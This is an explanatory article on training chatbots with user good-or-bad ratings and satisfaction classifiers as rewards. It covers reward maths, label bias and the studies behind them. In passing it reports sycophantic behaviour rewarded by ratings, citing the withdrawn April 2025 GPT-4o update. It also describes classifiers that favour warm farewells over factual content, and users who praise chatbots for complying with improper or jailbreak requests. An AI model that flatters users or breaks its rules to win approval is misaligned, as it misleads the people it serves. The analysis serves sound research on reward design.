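# Training chatbots on users' good-or-bad ratings, and the limits of a satisfaction classifier as reward

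## From a user's rating to a changed chatbot

Many chatbots show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each reply. The companies that run these chatbots collect the ratings, and some use them to train later versions. One method uses a second model, a satisfaction classifier, which takes a conversation and a reply and estimates the probability that the user will mark the reply as good. A developer can use that estimate to choose among several candidate replies before the user sees any. The developer can also use it as a reward, a number that further training pushes the chatbot to increase.

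The method is closely related to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits with the success of ChatGPT's release. The difference is that the product's users rate replies one at a time, whereas in standard RLHF paid annotators compare replies.

Developers want these ratings because they come from the person the reply was for, in a real conversation with the system. Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, a study from Meta, that chatbots at the time learned from human writing and conversations between humans, and that conversations between people and chatbots can be quite different. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) add in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, also from Meta, that annotators follow guidelines, so their judgments may not match what everyday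 users care about.

### One reply and its mark

Suppose a man bought a kettle five weeks ago and it has started to leak. He pastes the shop's returns policy into a chatbot and asks whether he can get his money back. The policy gives refunds for thirty days and free repairs for two years. The chatbot tells him he is too late for a refund, explains how to claim the repair, and ends with a friendly line about hoping he can make tea again soon. He presses thumbs-down because he wanted a refund.

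When a user rates a reply, the developer collects the whole conversation along with the rating. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a help page for ChatGPT users, says the company may then train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar arrangement for Claude. The company stores the full conversation for up to five years, unlinks it from the user's ID before using it, and may train models on it. Developers need the conversation because a "bad" rating means little without the question that came before the reply.

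Engineers then turn the record into a training example. In the format of Han and colleagues, an example holds up to ten turns of history, the user's latest message, the chatbot's reply, and a 0 or a 1. In symbols:

- $x$ is the context, meaning everything in the conversation up to and including the user's latest message.
- $y$ is the reply.
- $s \in \{0,1\}$ is the label, 1 for good and 0 for bad.

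In the kettle example, $x$ contains the policy and the question, $y$ is the answer about the repair, and $s = 0$. The triple $(x, y, s)$ does not include the user's reason for pressing the button.

A thumbs-down is an explicit signal because the user chose to rate the reply. A label can also come from an implicit signal, which is something the user does without rating anything. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes two classifiers trained for Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One predicts a thumbs-up, and the other predicts whether the user will continue the conversation within ten minutes. Both fit the same notation, though continuing a conversation is rather different from saying that a reply was good.

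From many such triples the developer trains the satisfaction classifier. Its output is the score,

$$r(x,y) \approx P(s = 1 \mid x, y),$$

a number between 0 and 1. If enough users reject answers like the one about the kettle, the classifier learns to give such answers low scores, and a chatbot that trains on the scores will produce fewer of them. Then the new chatbot goes out, talks to people, and gathers new marks. Xu and colleagues went round this loop twice, with crowdworkers in the place of ordinary users. After each chatbot turn the worker marked the reply as satisfactory or not; the team trained new models on the first batch of feedback, deployed those, and collected a second batch. Together with a test set on unfamiliar tasks, this came to more than 210,000 utterances from workers and chatbots.

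### How the chat model changes

The chat model is the language model that writes the replies. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

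where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Because of the random draws, the same $x$ can produce many different replies. Researchers in reinforcement learning call $\pi_\theta$ the policy. It helps to think of it as a distribution over replies, since every method of improvement amounts to moving probability from some replies to others.

Fine-tuning means further training of a model that has already learned to produce text. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies contexts with target replies, and training raises the probability of each token in the target by minimising $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$. The model learns to imitate the targets, so somebody has to find replies worth imitating. A thumbs-down does not supply one, so the kettle triple contains an answer to avoid but no better answer to imitate.

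In reinforcement learning, a chatbot model learns from responses it writes itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes high-rated responses more likely and low-rated ones less likely. The rating can combine several signals with different weights. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were one of these signals in the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew within days.

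The trouble with a learned reward is that the classifier has only seen certain kinds of reply, and its estimates get less trustworthy as the chat model moves away from them. So developers keep a saved copy of the chat model, usually from just before this stage of training. This is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training then carries a charge for moving away from it, and the usual measure of the movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

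$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Divergence is measured in nats when the formula uses natural logarithms. Two identical distributions have a divergence of 0. Suppose the reference model gives only two answers to a question, each half the time, and after training the model gives the first answer nine times in ten. The divergence is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2$, or about 0.37 nats. The formula has no term for quality, so it penalises a move towards better replies as much as an equally large move towards worse ones.

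With the score as reward, training looks for the weights that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the average runs over contexts and over replies that the chat model itself writes, and $\beta$ sets the price of a nat. At $\beta = 0.1$ the shift in the example costs about 0.037. It moves 40 percentage points of probability onto the first answer, so it beats staying put once that answer scores a little over 0.09 more than the other.

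### Paid comparisons and users' marks

That objective is the same as in RLHF, with only the source of the reward changed. In standard RLHF the reward comes from a model trained on human comparisons. Researchers first developed the technique for simulated robots and Atari games, and later used it to improve language models' summaries of text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it at OpenAI to a much broader range of requests to make InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. They hired about 40 contractors using a screening test and gave them detailed written instructions. The contractors ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt. A ranking of $K$ replies contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 comparisons.

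From those pairs the team trained a reward model. Call its output $g(x,y)$, to keep it apart from the score $r$. The training fits the probability that an annotator prefers reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$ as

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(g(x,y_w) - g(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The predicted preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their values of $g$, so adding 5 to every value changes none of the predictions. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting the rewards until replies written by their contractors averaged 0. The added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the fit. Comparisons can therefore show that one answer is better than another, but not whether either is good, and they give no direct way to rank answers from different conversations.

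A binary label has roughly the opposite strengths. The man with the kettle made an absolute judgment of a sort when he rated one reply bad, but he saw no second reply. We can't tell from his label whether he would have liked another answer better or would have rejected any honest answer.

It is also hard to tell what a user's rating refers to. A single rating at the end of a long conversation may concern the last reply, an earlier one, or something in the user's own request. When an annotator compares two replies to the same context, any difference in the verdict has to come from the replies or from noise in the annotator's judgment. Han and colleagues tried to measure how much accuracy is lost by training on single replies instead of pairs. They took a public dataset of paired comparisons from Anthropic, kept one reply at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if the annotator had preferred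 it and 0 if not. A classifier trained on these single replies was 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than a reward model trained on full pairs, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. This result is encouraging for the single-reply format, but it is weaker evidence about users' ratings, because the annotators saw both replies when they judged.

Lambert puts a smaller contract for comparison data at roughly half a million dollars, with deliveries over about six weeks, and expects the buyer to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. User ratings cost the developer almost nothing, but they are scarce. In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, about one chatbot message in a thousand received a heart. Nobody screens the users or tells them what "good" should mean.

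Data from paid contractors is noisy too. The contractors who produced the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A developer can hardly compute a similar agreement rate for users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because two users almost never rate the same reply in the same conversation.

Who gives the judgment probably matters more than its format. An annotator has instructions and the time to check a claim, and could read the returns policy and confirm that thirty days had passed. But the annotator doesn't know why the user asked the question. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors had not written the prompts and had to guess from the text what the user intended. The user knows what he wanted, but may not know whether the answer is true. Nie and colleagues used annotators' preferences as the main reward and classifiers of user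 behaviour as an auxiliary one. They reasoned that user signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering, whereas the team could control the quality of the preference data.

### Satisfaction, label and score

Three quantities are easy to confuse. *Satisfaction* is how well a reply served the user. Nobody observes it directly, and even the user may not know it when rating the reply. The *label* is the recorded rating, good or bad. The *score* is the classifier's estimate of the probability of a good label.

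The kettle reply shows how satisfaction, the label and the classifier's score can differ. Satisfaction is high because the reply was correct and told the man how to get the kettle mended for free. The label is 0 because he gave it a thumbs-down. OpenAI remarks that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", and something did go wrong here, but it was the refund rather than the reply. Suppose the classifier gives the reply a score of 0.7.

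That score does not by itself contradict the label. A reply that pleases seven users in ten should score 0.7, even though the other three will mark it bad. But if only 20 of 100 users in the same position would press thumbs-up, the score should be 0.2, and the classifier is badly off. Such an error is plausible, because Han and colleagues found that their own classifier favoured warm, emotional language and many farewells, and they judged it poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. The friendly line about the tea could raise the score regardless of the reply's content.

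The score of 0.7 is closer to the truth about this reply than the user's label is, but only by luck. If the chatbot had cheerfully told the man he could still get his money back, a classifier of this kind might have given the reply 0.7 again, or more. He would have pressed thumbs-up, making the label 1, but his satisfaction would have been low once he drove to the shop and learned that the refund period had ended.

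The two errors need different remedies. More labels and a better classifier can bring the score closer to the ratings users would give. They would not help the man at the counter, because even a perfect classifier would have predicted his thumbs-up. Han and colleagues state that they do not claim to optimise users' true satisfaction, and they call their binary signals practical proxies for it.

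## What a good-or-bad label records

Labels come from user actions as different as tapping a heart and closing the app, and how well a label indicates satisfaction depends on the action. The table lists the signals that developers and researchers have turned into labels.

| Signal | Usual rule | What it could mean besides satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Up is 1, down is 0 | The user likes or dislikes the news, or is rating an earlier reply or the whole app |
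| Heart or other emoji | Heart is 1, silence is 0 | Thanks, a goodbye, affection for the character |
| Star rating | 1 at or above a chosen number of stars | Politeness or habit |
| Request for a new reply | 0 if the user asks, otherwise 1 | Curiosity about what else the chatbot might write |
| Continuing or leaving | 1 if the user writes again | The problem is still unsolved; a user who leaves may have finished |
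| Wording of the next message | Praise is 1, complaint is 0 | The user has thought of a new requirement, or is egging the chatbot on |

Most users do nothing after most replies, so the rule for silence decides most of the labels. Han and colleagues counted a reply without a heart as 0. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) labelled replies on Chai, an app where people talk to artificial friends and fictional characters. They counted a reply as 1 unless the user asked the app to regenerate it. A user who did nothing would be recorded as dissatisfied under the first rule and satisfied under the second.

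Irvine and colleagues also labelled replies by whether the conversation went on. In the simplest version, a reply gets a 1 if the user answers it, so the last reply of every conversation gets a 0, however good it was. On an entertainment app, a 0 may be a fair sign that the user was bored. But if the first reply tells the man with the leaking kettle how to claim his free repair, he closes the app and the reply gets a 0, whereas a muddled reply that he has to query gets a 1.

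Whether a user continues also depends on more than the text of the reply. When Chai added an artificial delay, conversations became 3% shorter with one second and 6% shorter with two. Continuation and requests for a new reply also measure different things. In Chai's live tests, a classifier trained on continuation did more to lengthen conversations, while one trained on requests for a new reply did more to bring users back a month later. Using star ratings also requires choosing a threshold between good and bad, which matters on an app where 84.3% of ratings give the top mark.

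Clicks carry some information about whether people like the product. Han and colleagues compared Meta AI users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for factors such as the number of prompts they had sent. Users whose heart ratio was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active. A thumbs-up ratio ten points higher went with 5% higher odds, and a thumbs-down ratio ten points higher with 7% lower odds. But these are correlations across users, and a cheerful person who enjoys the app may both tap hearts and come back, regardless of what any particular reply was like. Hearts also clustered in certain kinds of conversation, including bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing.

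### Satisfied users who say nothing

Suppose, to keep things simple, that each reply either satisfies its user or does not, that the user knows which, and that nobody presses the wrong button. (The man with the kettle breaks this assumption, but his is a separate problem.) Write $q = 1$ for a reply that satisfies. If the developer counts silence as 0, a label of 1 requires two things: the reply has to satisfy, and the user has to bother to react. So

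$$P(s=1 \mid x,y) = P(q=1 \mid x,y)\; P(\text{user reacts} \mid q=1, x, y).$$

Without the assumption there would be a second term, for dissatisfied users who press thumbs-up anyway.

A classifier trained on these labels learns the chance that a user is satisfied multiplied by the chance that a satisfied user reacts, and it can't separate the two from its data. This would do little harm if satisfied users reacted equally often to every reply, because all the scores would shrink in the same proportion and the ranking of replies would stay the same. But the ranking can be wrong when some replies draw more clicks than others from equally satisfied users.

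In a hypothetical case, a chatbot sends 100,000 replies, and 70% of them satisfy the user. Satisfied users press thumbs-up 0.2% of the time, and dissatisfied users press thumbs-down 1% of the time. That gives 70,000 × 0.002 = 140 thumbs-up and 30,000 × 0.01 = 300 thumbs-down. A developer who looks only at rated replies sees 140 good labels out of 440, or 32%, although the true satisfaction rate is 70%. A developer who also counts unrated replies as bad gets 99,860 bad labels, 69,860 of which belong to replies that satisfied the user.

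Now suppose half of the replies end with a warm farewell. The farewell doesn't change anyone's satisfaction, but it doubles the rate at which satisfied users click, from 0.2% to 0.4%.

| Invented case | Plain replies | Replies with a farewell |
|---|---|---|
| Number sent | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Number that satisfy | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 70 | 140 |
| Thumbs-down | 150 | 150 |
| Score the classifier learns, silence as 0 | 0.14% | 0.28% |
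| Score the classifier learns, rated replies only | 32% | 48% |

If an unrated reply counts as 0, a plain reply that satisfied every user would score 0.2%, less than the 0.28% for a farewell reply that satisfies 70% of users. A farewell reply that satisfied only half of them would also score 0.2%. Training only on rated replies reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, because a plain reply would still have to satisfy about 82% of users to match the 48% scored by the farewell reply that satisfies 70%.

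In Han and colleagues' training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive a heart as the average message. Some of that gap may be real satisfaction, since people often say goodbye after a conversation that went well, but we can't determine how much from the hearts alone.

### Reweighting the clicks

Inverse-propensity weighting is a standard statistical correction for data in which some cases are more likely to appear than others. It weights each rating by $1/e_i$, where the propensity $e_i$ is the probability that reply $i$ gets a rating. A reply with a propensity of 0.002 has a 1 in 500 chance of being rated, and its rating gets a weight of 500, so on average it contributes 1, as it would if users rated every reply.

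In the first version of the invented case, each thumbs-up represents 500 satisfied users and each thumbs-down represents 100 dissatisfied ones. The 140 ups become 70,000 and the 300 downs become 30,000, so the estimate is the correct 70%. The farewell's advantage also disappears, because each of its 140 ups now counts 250 times and each of the 70 plain ones counts 500 times, so both total 35,000. To train a classifier with these weights, the developer multiplies each example's loss by its weight.

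But the weights came from click rates invented for the example. A real developer sees only 140 ups, 300 downs and 99,560 responses with no rating. Those counts fit a chatbot that satisfies users 70% of the time, with the click rates above. They fit equally well if it satisfies users 50% of the time and the click rates are 0.28% for satisfied users and 0.6% for dissatisfied ones, or if it satisfies users 32% of the time and everyone clicks at about 0.44%. If clicking depended only on things in the logs, such as the topic or the type of phone, the developer could estimate the propensities from those. Here it depends on satisfaction, which is unknown for users who didn't click.

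Asking for ratings helps somewhat. Chai requests one on 5% of replies, so users don't choose when they are asked, though they can still ignore the request. Even when click rates are known, rates this low make the estimate noisy. If 140 clicks count 500 times each, the estimate of 70,000 satisfied users has a 95% margin of error of about 12,000 either way.

### What users type when they react

Public chat logs show feedback that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't, because they include the user's next message. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains a million conversations with 25 models. After removing offensive and non-English conversations, they had 223 left, and found 101 cases of feedback in 77 of them. Users repeated or rephrased their request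 37 times, asked for clarification 24 times, and told the chatbot it was wrong 31 times, supplying a correction in 18 of those cases. They expressed approval 9 times. Don-Yehiya and colleagues find the imbalance unsurprising, since correcting a chatbot may get the user a better answer, while thanking it is less useful.

A larger count gave a similar result. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, the logs of a free GPT service whose users agreed to share their conversations. The model classified 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. When the researchers read a sample, they found that about 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous reply.

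Users also often say nothing after a bad reply. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared their figures with a sample of 100 conversations from a 2019 chatbot, in which annotators had marked 48 errors but only 11 pieces of feedback. A developer who treated the lack of a complaint as approval would have labelled most of those errors as good.

Deciding whether a user's message expresses approval or complaint takes judgment. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, annotated every user turn after the first in 109 conversations from LMSYS and WildChat. Two of them independently labelled about half of the conversations, and agreed on whether a turn was positive, negative or neither with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Liu and colleagues found feedback in more than half of the user turns late in a conversation, far above the 18% that Peng and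 colleagues found. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of feedback. Liu and colleagues included rephrased requests and requests for missing information, while Peng and colleagues counted as neutral anything that did not explicitly express an opinion. Automatic labelling adds further errors. The labeller that Don-Yehiya and colleagues built in 2024 found 58 of the 101 cases, along with 76 false ones.

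Praise gets a label of 1 whatever the user is praising. In each of two datasets, LMSYS and WildChat, Liu and colleagues compared a thousand user messages that had led to praise with random messages and with messages that had led to complaints. The messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic in both datasets, and when the researchers read them, they found that users tended to praise a chatbot for not refusing an improper request. In LMSYS, where people come largely to test models, the praised replies also answered the lowest-quality prompts. Many of these prompts were attempts at jailbreaking, or getting a model to break its own rules, and the users were encouraging it to go further. In WildChat, where people mostly brought real tasks, praise followed the best-written prompts.

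Complaints have a different weakness in that many apply only to some users. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a model to judge whether each piece of negative feedback from real conversations should apply to every future user with the same question. The model accepted 47.9% as applying to everyone, and a human who checked 165 of its decisions agreed with 86.1%. In an example of the rejected kind, a user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. The recipe may have been a good answer to the original request, and a 0 on it would teach the classifier something false about pasta recipes in general.

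### Does the feedback help?

Researchers disagree about how much can be learned from this feedback. Liu and colleagues took replies that had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements for each, one from the question alone and one from the question, the old reply and the complaint. On LMSYS, a reward model scored the version written with the complaint higher only 48% of the time when its input included the complaint, and 19% of the time when it did not. Training smaller models on the versions written with complaints helped in most cases on a benchmark of short questions, but on a harder benchmark it did worse than training on new replies to randomly chosen questions.

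Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) blame the automatic judge. They made four faulty versions of each of 500 good replies, introducing a different kind of error each time, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing crucial detail. Two models then revised the 2,000 faulty replies with and without feedback. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 95.6% with feedback and 86.3% without, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B repaired 77.9% and 42.7%. For the cases that Gemini 3 Flash had repaired only with feedback, the researchers showed both revisions to a stronger Gemini model. It preferred the repaired reply just 54.6% of the time, and 34% of the time on complaints from real users.

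The results with planted errors give good reason to think that such judges miss real corrections, which weakens the negative half of Liu and colleagues' evidence. The results on real conversations are less reliable. For those conversations, a human annotator and the automatic check on whether a reply had been repaired agreed at a kappa of only 0.24, against 0.81 for the planted errors. "Repaired" in that part of the study also means roughly that the new reply did what the complaint asked, which clearly favors the version whose writer had read the complaint.

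In a smaller test that resembles a thumbs-down, Don-Yehiya and colleagues told the models only that the reply was wrong. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 86.3% to 89.7%, compared with 95.6% after a full explanation. Qwen3-8B rose from 49.2% to 59.5%, compared with 80.8% after the explanation. Knowing only that the reply was wrong therefore improved the scores by about a third as much as a full explanation did. A real thumbs-down would probably help less, because the reply in this test always contained an error, and the models had to correct one reply rather than learn something for the next conversation.

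### Trolls and refused requests

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, studied users who mislabel on purpose. The labels marked messages as safe or unsafe rather than recording satisfaction. The team assigned reliably labeled messages to simulated users, about ten each, and made half of the users trolls who flipped 80% of their labels. A classifier trained on 200 messages from honest users had an error rate of 4% on clean test data, compared with 31% when the trolls were included.

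To find bad labels, Ju and colleagues split the training data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and had it predict the labels in the part left out. They treated a label as suspect if it differed from the prediction. Removing suspect labels individually cut the error to 19%. Removing every label from users whose labels differed from the predictions too often gave an error of 23%, because it also discarded those users' correct labels. Removing the worst users entirely and then the suspect labels of the rest worked best, cutting the error to 12%. Knowing exactly which labels were false would have given 8%.

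The combined method failed against one kind of troll, who sends only subtly unsafe messages and marks them all as safe. Its error rate on that data was 28%, compared with 21% for ordinary training. Ju and colleagues suspect this was partly because the data contained no correctly labelled messages of the same kind for the model to learn from. They also tried the idea on messages to BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot, and found that a user's other messages helped identify the bad ones. Those users had not rated anything, so the result supports using the method to spot bad messages but doesn't show whether it works for ratings.

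This method would be hard to apply to satisfaction. Whether a message is safe has a more or less settled answer, so a user who keeps disagreeing with everyone else is probably careless or malicious. But a user who keeps disliking replies that others like may want something different, and the filter would discard those ratings. Losing them could make the reward model worse, because Peng and colleagues found that a reward model trained on the same amount of data from ten times as many users did consistently better. The filter also needs several labels per person. At the click rate in the invented case, an average user would receive about 2,300 replies before leaving ten ratings.

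Later systems have dealt with the narrower problem of users giving bad ratings to proper refusals. Han and colleagues noticed that their classifier had learned this bias. They tried removing such examples with a small safety classifier but saw little improvement, so they kept the adversarial data and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract it. Peng and colleagues had a language model check whether negative feedback had followed a justified refusal, and corrected about 572 labels in a dataset of 186,000.

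Liu and colleagues found no link between refusals and complaints, but refusals made up under 3% of the replies they examined, so they could easily have missed an effect of this size. The effect was still large enough to matter on a test where a reward model chooses between two replies. Peng and colleagues' smaller model picked the proper refusal of a sensitive request 90.4% of the time with the corrected labels and 28.5% without them. However, the correction also reduced how often the same model picked the helpful answer to harmless requests, from 97.0% to 72.0%.

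## Training the satisfaction classifier

Developers usually build a satisfaction classifier from an existing language model, because that model has already learned a good deal about language. Han and colleagues started from the 8-billion-parameter, instruction-following version of Llama 3, Meta's openly released model. The network reads the conversation and the reply as one sequence of tokens and computes a vector, a long list of numbers, at each position. In a chat model, a final layer turns the latest vector into the next-token probabilities. The developer swaps that layer for a classification head, which turns the vector into a single number. In the simplest design,

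$$z = w \cdot h + b, \qquad r(x,y) = \sigma(z),$$

where $h$ is the vector at the last token of the reply, and $w$ and $b$ are the head's weights. The function $\sigma$ is the one from the comparison model, and it converts any $z$ into a score between 0 and 1.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise the binary cross-entropy over $n$ labelled replies:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[s_i \log r(x_i,y_i) + (1-s_i)\log\big(1-r(x_i,y_i)\big)\Big].$$

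The loss on one reply is small when the score is close to the label, and it grows steeply as the score approaches the opposite label. The kettle reply had a score of 0.7 and a thumbs-down, so its loss is $-\ln 0.3$, or about 1.2. With a score of 0.99, the loss would have been about 4.6.

This loss trains the score to estimate the probability of a good label. Each gradient descent step changes $z$ in proportion to $r - s$, so at a score of 0.7 a thumbs-down lowers $z$ by an amount proportional to 0.7, and a thumbs-up raises it by an amount proportional to 0.3. If seven users in ten would press thumbs-up, these changes cancel on average and the score stays at 0.7. In practice almost every conversation is unique, so the classifier has to estimate the rate from similar replies. The score also estimates only how often users give good labels. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for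 LLM Alignment* (2026) likewise treats such labels as the joint result of a preference and a decision to react.

### When good labels are rare

Users hearted only 0.1% of replies, so about one in eight training batches of 128 examples would contain a heart. Han and colleagues therefore made hearted replies 10% of their million training examples. This gives the classifier far more hearts to learn from, but its score then overestimates how often users would heart a reply in practice.

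Suppose the developer keeps a fraction $a$ of the replies with good labels and a fraction $b$ of the others. If replies of some kind get a good label with probability $p$ in traffic, their odds in the training data are

$$\frac{a\,p}{b\,(1-p)} = \frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

So the sampling multiplies the odds by the same factor for every kind of reply. Here the factor is $(0.1/0.9)/(0.001/0.999)$, or 111. To get back to the rate in traffic, the developer divides the odds by 111, which gives

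$$p = \frac{r}{r + 111\,(1-r)}.$$

| Classifier's score | Rate of good labels in traffic |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10% |
| 0.50 | 0.89% |
| 0.90 | 7.5% |
| 0.99 | 47% |

Subtracting $\ln 111$, about 4.71, from $z$ has the same effect. The correction never changes the order of replies to one prompt, since a higher score always converts to a higher rate. A developer who only reranks replies can therefore ignore it, but one who sets a threshold can't. A cut-off of 0.5 on the uncorrected score selects replies that get hearts about nine times as often as the average reply, which doesn't mean that most users approve of them.

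A chat model with a higher average score can even receive fewer hearts. If one model's replies all score 0.5, and another's score 0.05 half the time and 0.9 the other half, the first has the higher mean, 0.5 against 0.475. But in real traffic, users would give hearts to 0.9% of the first model's replies and 3.8% of the second's.

The scale also matters when the developer adds the score to other rewards, such as one for helpfulness. On the raw scale, going from 0.5 to 0.6 adds as much reward as going from 0.8 to 0.9, although the first step raises the heart rate by 0.4 percentage points and the second by 4. On the corrected scale, most scores are so close to zero that the reward would need a much larger weight to have much effect. Han and colleagues seem to have used raw scores, since they report a mean score of 0.022 for a chat model trained without the heart reward, while only about 0.1%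 of its replies got hearts in live use.

### Separating replies to the same prompt

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such a classifier, because one that predicted "no heart" for every reply would be right 99.9% of the time in traffic and 90% of the time on the training mix. Researchers often report balanced accuracy instead, the average of the accuracy on good replies and the accuracy on bad ones, which is 50% for a classifier that always gives the same answer. AUROC, also common, is the probability that a randomly chosen reply with a good label scores higher than a randomly chosen one without. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, whatever the share of good labels. Han and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.85 on 5,000 conversations that took place after all those in the training data.

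But both measures pool replies from different conversations, so the classifier can do well on them by learning which conversations get good labels. Suppose a fifth of conversations are affectionate chats and get nine-tenths of the hearts. A classifier that gave every reply in an affectionate chat the same high score, and every other reply the same low one, would reach an AUROC of 0.85 without using the content of the reply. It would be useless for reranking because all the candidate replies in a conversation would get the same score.

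One way to see the difference is to split $z$ into a part that depends only on the conversation and a part that depends on the reply as well:

$$z(x,y) = u(x) + v(x,y).$$

When the classifier compares two replies to the same prompt, $u(x)$ cancels. A pooled AUROC gives credit for both parts.

A developer can check how much the classifier relies on the conversation rather than the reply by training a second classifier with the reply removed. If the second classifier gets an AUROC of 0.82 and the full one gets 0.85, most of the full classifier's apparent skill comes from the conversation. For a more direct test, the developer can take several replies to the same prompt, each rated by people, and count how often the classifier scores the better reply higher. Ordinary logs rarely contain such sets, so the developer has to collect them, for instance by showing people two replies to the same message.

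The prompt can also shift a reward model's scores. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a test of a public reward model in which the reply stayed the same and only a demographic detail in the prompt changed. The model gave the reply a systematically higher reward when the prompt described a white or male person. A constant bonus like this doesn't affect training that compares replies only within a prompt, but it would affect a threshold that applies to every conversation. *Poolwise* (2026) found that 17 released reward models all gave lower average scores to replies to longer prompts. For 10 of them, the drop was clearly larger than the drop in human ratings.

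A result from Han and colleagues bears on whether a classifier trained on binary labels can distinguish between replies to the same prompt. They used the heart classifier to score ten versions of the chat model on the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the mean scores with changes in the heart rate in A/B tests, which assign users at random to different versions. The correlation was 0.95. Because the prompts were the same for every version, the differences in score must have come from the replies, so the classifier was not only distinguishing between conversations. But a classifier that had learned little except to favour a warmer tone might also produce a high correlation, and a mean over 10,000 prompts can hide many cases where the classifier prefers the worse reply.

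The other result comes from the experiment with Anthropic's comparisons, where training on single replies lowered accuracy by 3%. It tested the choice between two replies directly, but under easier conditions. Because the training data included one reply chosen at random from each pair, every prompt was equally likely to be labeled 1 or 0, and the classifier could not predict the label from the prompt alone. Hearts are more common in certain kinds of conversation, so a classifier trained on them can use the kind of conversation to predict a heart without judging the reply.

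A model may still learn something about replies from labels spread over many prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports simulations in which comparing replies across prompts produced much better reward models when the two replies to each prompt were similar in quality, and did no evident harm when they differed. However, the simulations used a reward model in place of human judges, so they did not reproduce people's tendency to react more often in some conversations than in others.

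### Judging a reply by the user's answer

It is much easier to tell whether a reply was good after seeing what the user wrote next. In one conversation from *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019), a worker asked a chatbot about its favourite drink, and it replied that it loved animals and worked at a zoo. The worker typed "wrong answer". This self-feeding chatbot estimated its users' satisfaction from messages like this and collected new training examples for itself.

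The researchers trained the classifier on replies that crowdworkers had rated from 1 to 5. They counted a 1 as dissatisfied and a 3, 4 or 5 as satisfied, and discarded the 2s to separate the two groups. With only 1,000 rated replies, the classifier detected dissatisfaction with an F1 of 0.84, and with 40,000 it reached 0.90. (F1 combines the share of dissatisfaction predictions that are right with the share of dissatisfied cases found, and 1 is perfect.) Searching for common phrases of complaint reached 0.42, and treating the chatbot's own uncertainty as a sign of error reached 0.56.

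When the classifier's estimate of the user's satisfaction was above 0.5, the system saved the user's message as an example of what to say in a conversation. Otherwise the chatbot apologised and asked what it should have said, and the system trained on the answer. Hancock and colleagues tested whether the model could pick a person's actual next line out of 20 candidates. The new examples raised its accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7% when it started with 20,000 examples of human conversation, and from 44.7% to 46.3% when it started with 131,000.

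They had less success at finding very good replies. They retrained the classifier to separate replies rated 5 from those rated 1 to 3, using more than 34,000 examples. Even when it only had to find a tenth of the top replies, no more than 70% of its picks were right. Adding the chatbot's own replies to the training data, keeping only those with estimated satisfaction above 0.5, lowered the accuracy from 30.3% to 22.7%. Hancock and colleagues explain that users express confusion in a few common ways, whereas a conversation after a very good reply looks normal, so recognising a good reply is about as hard as writing one. Modern language models are far better at both, but the greater difficulty of detecting very good replies than bad ones is a problem for reranking, which has to pick the best of several decent candidates.

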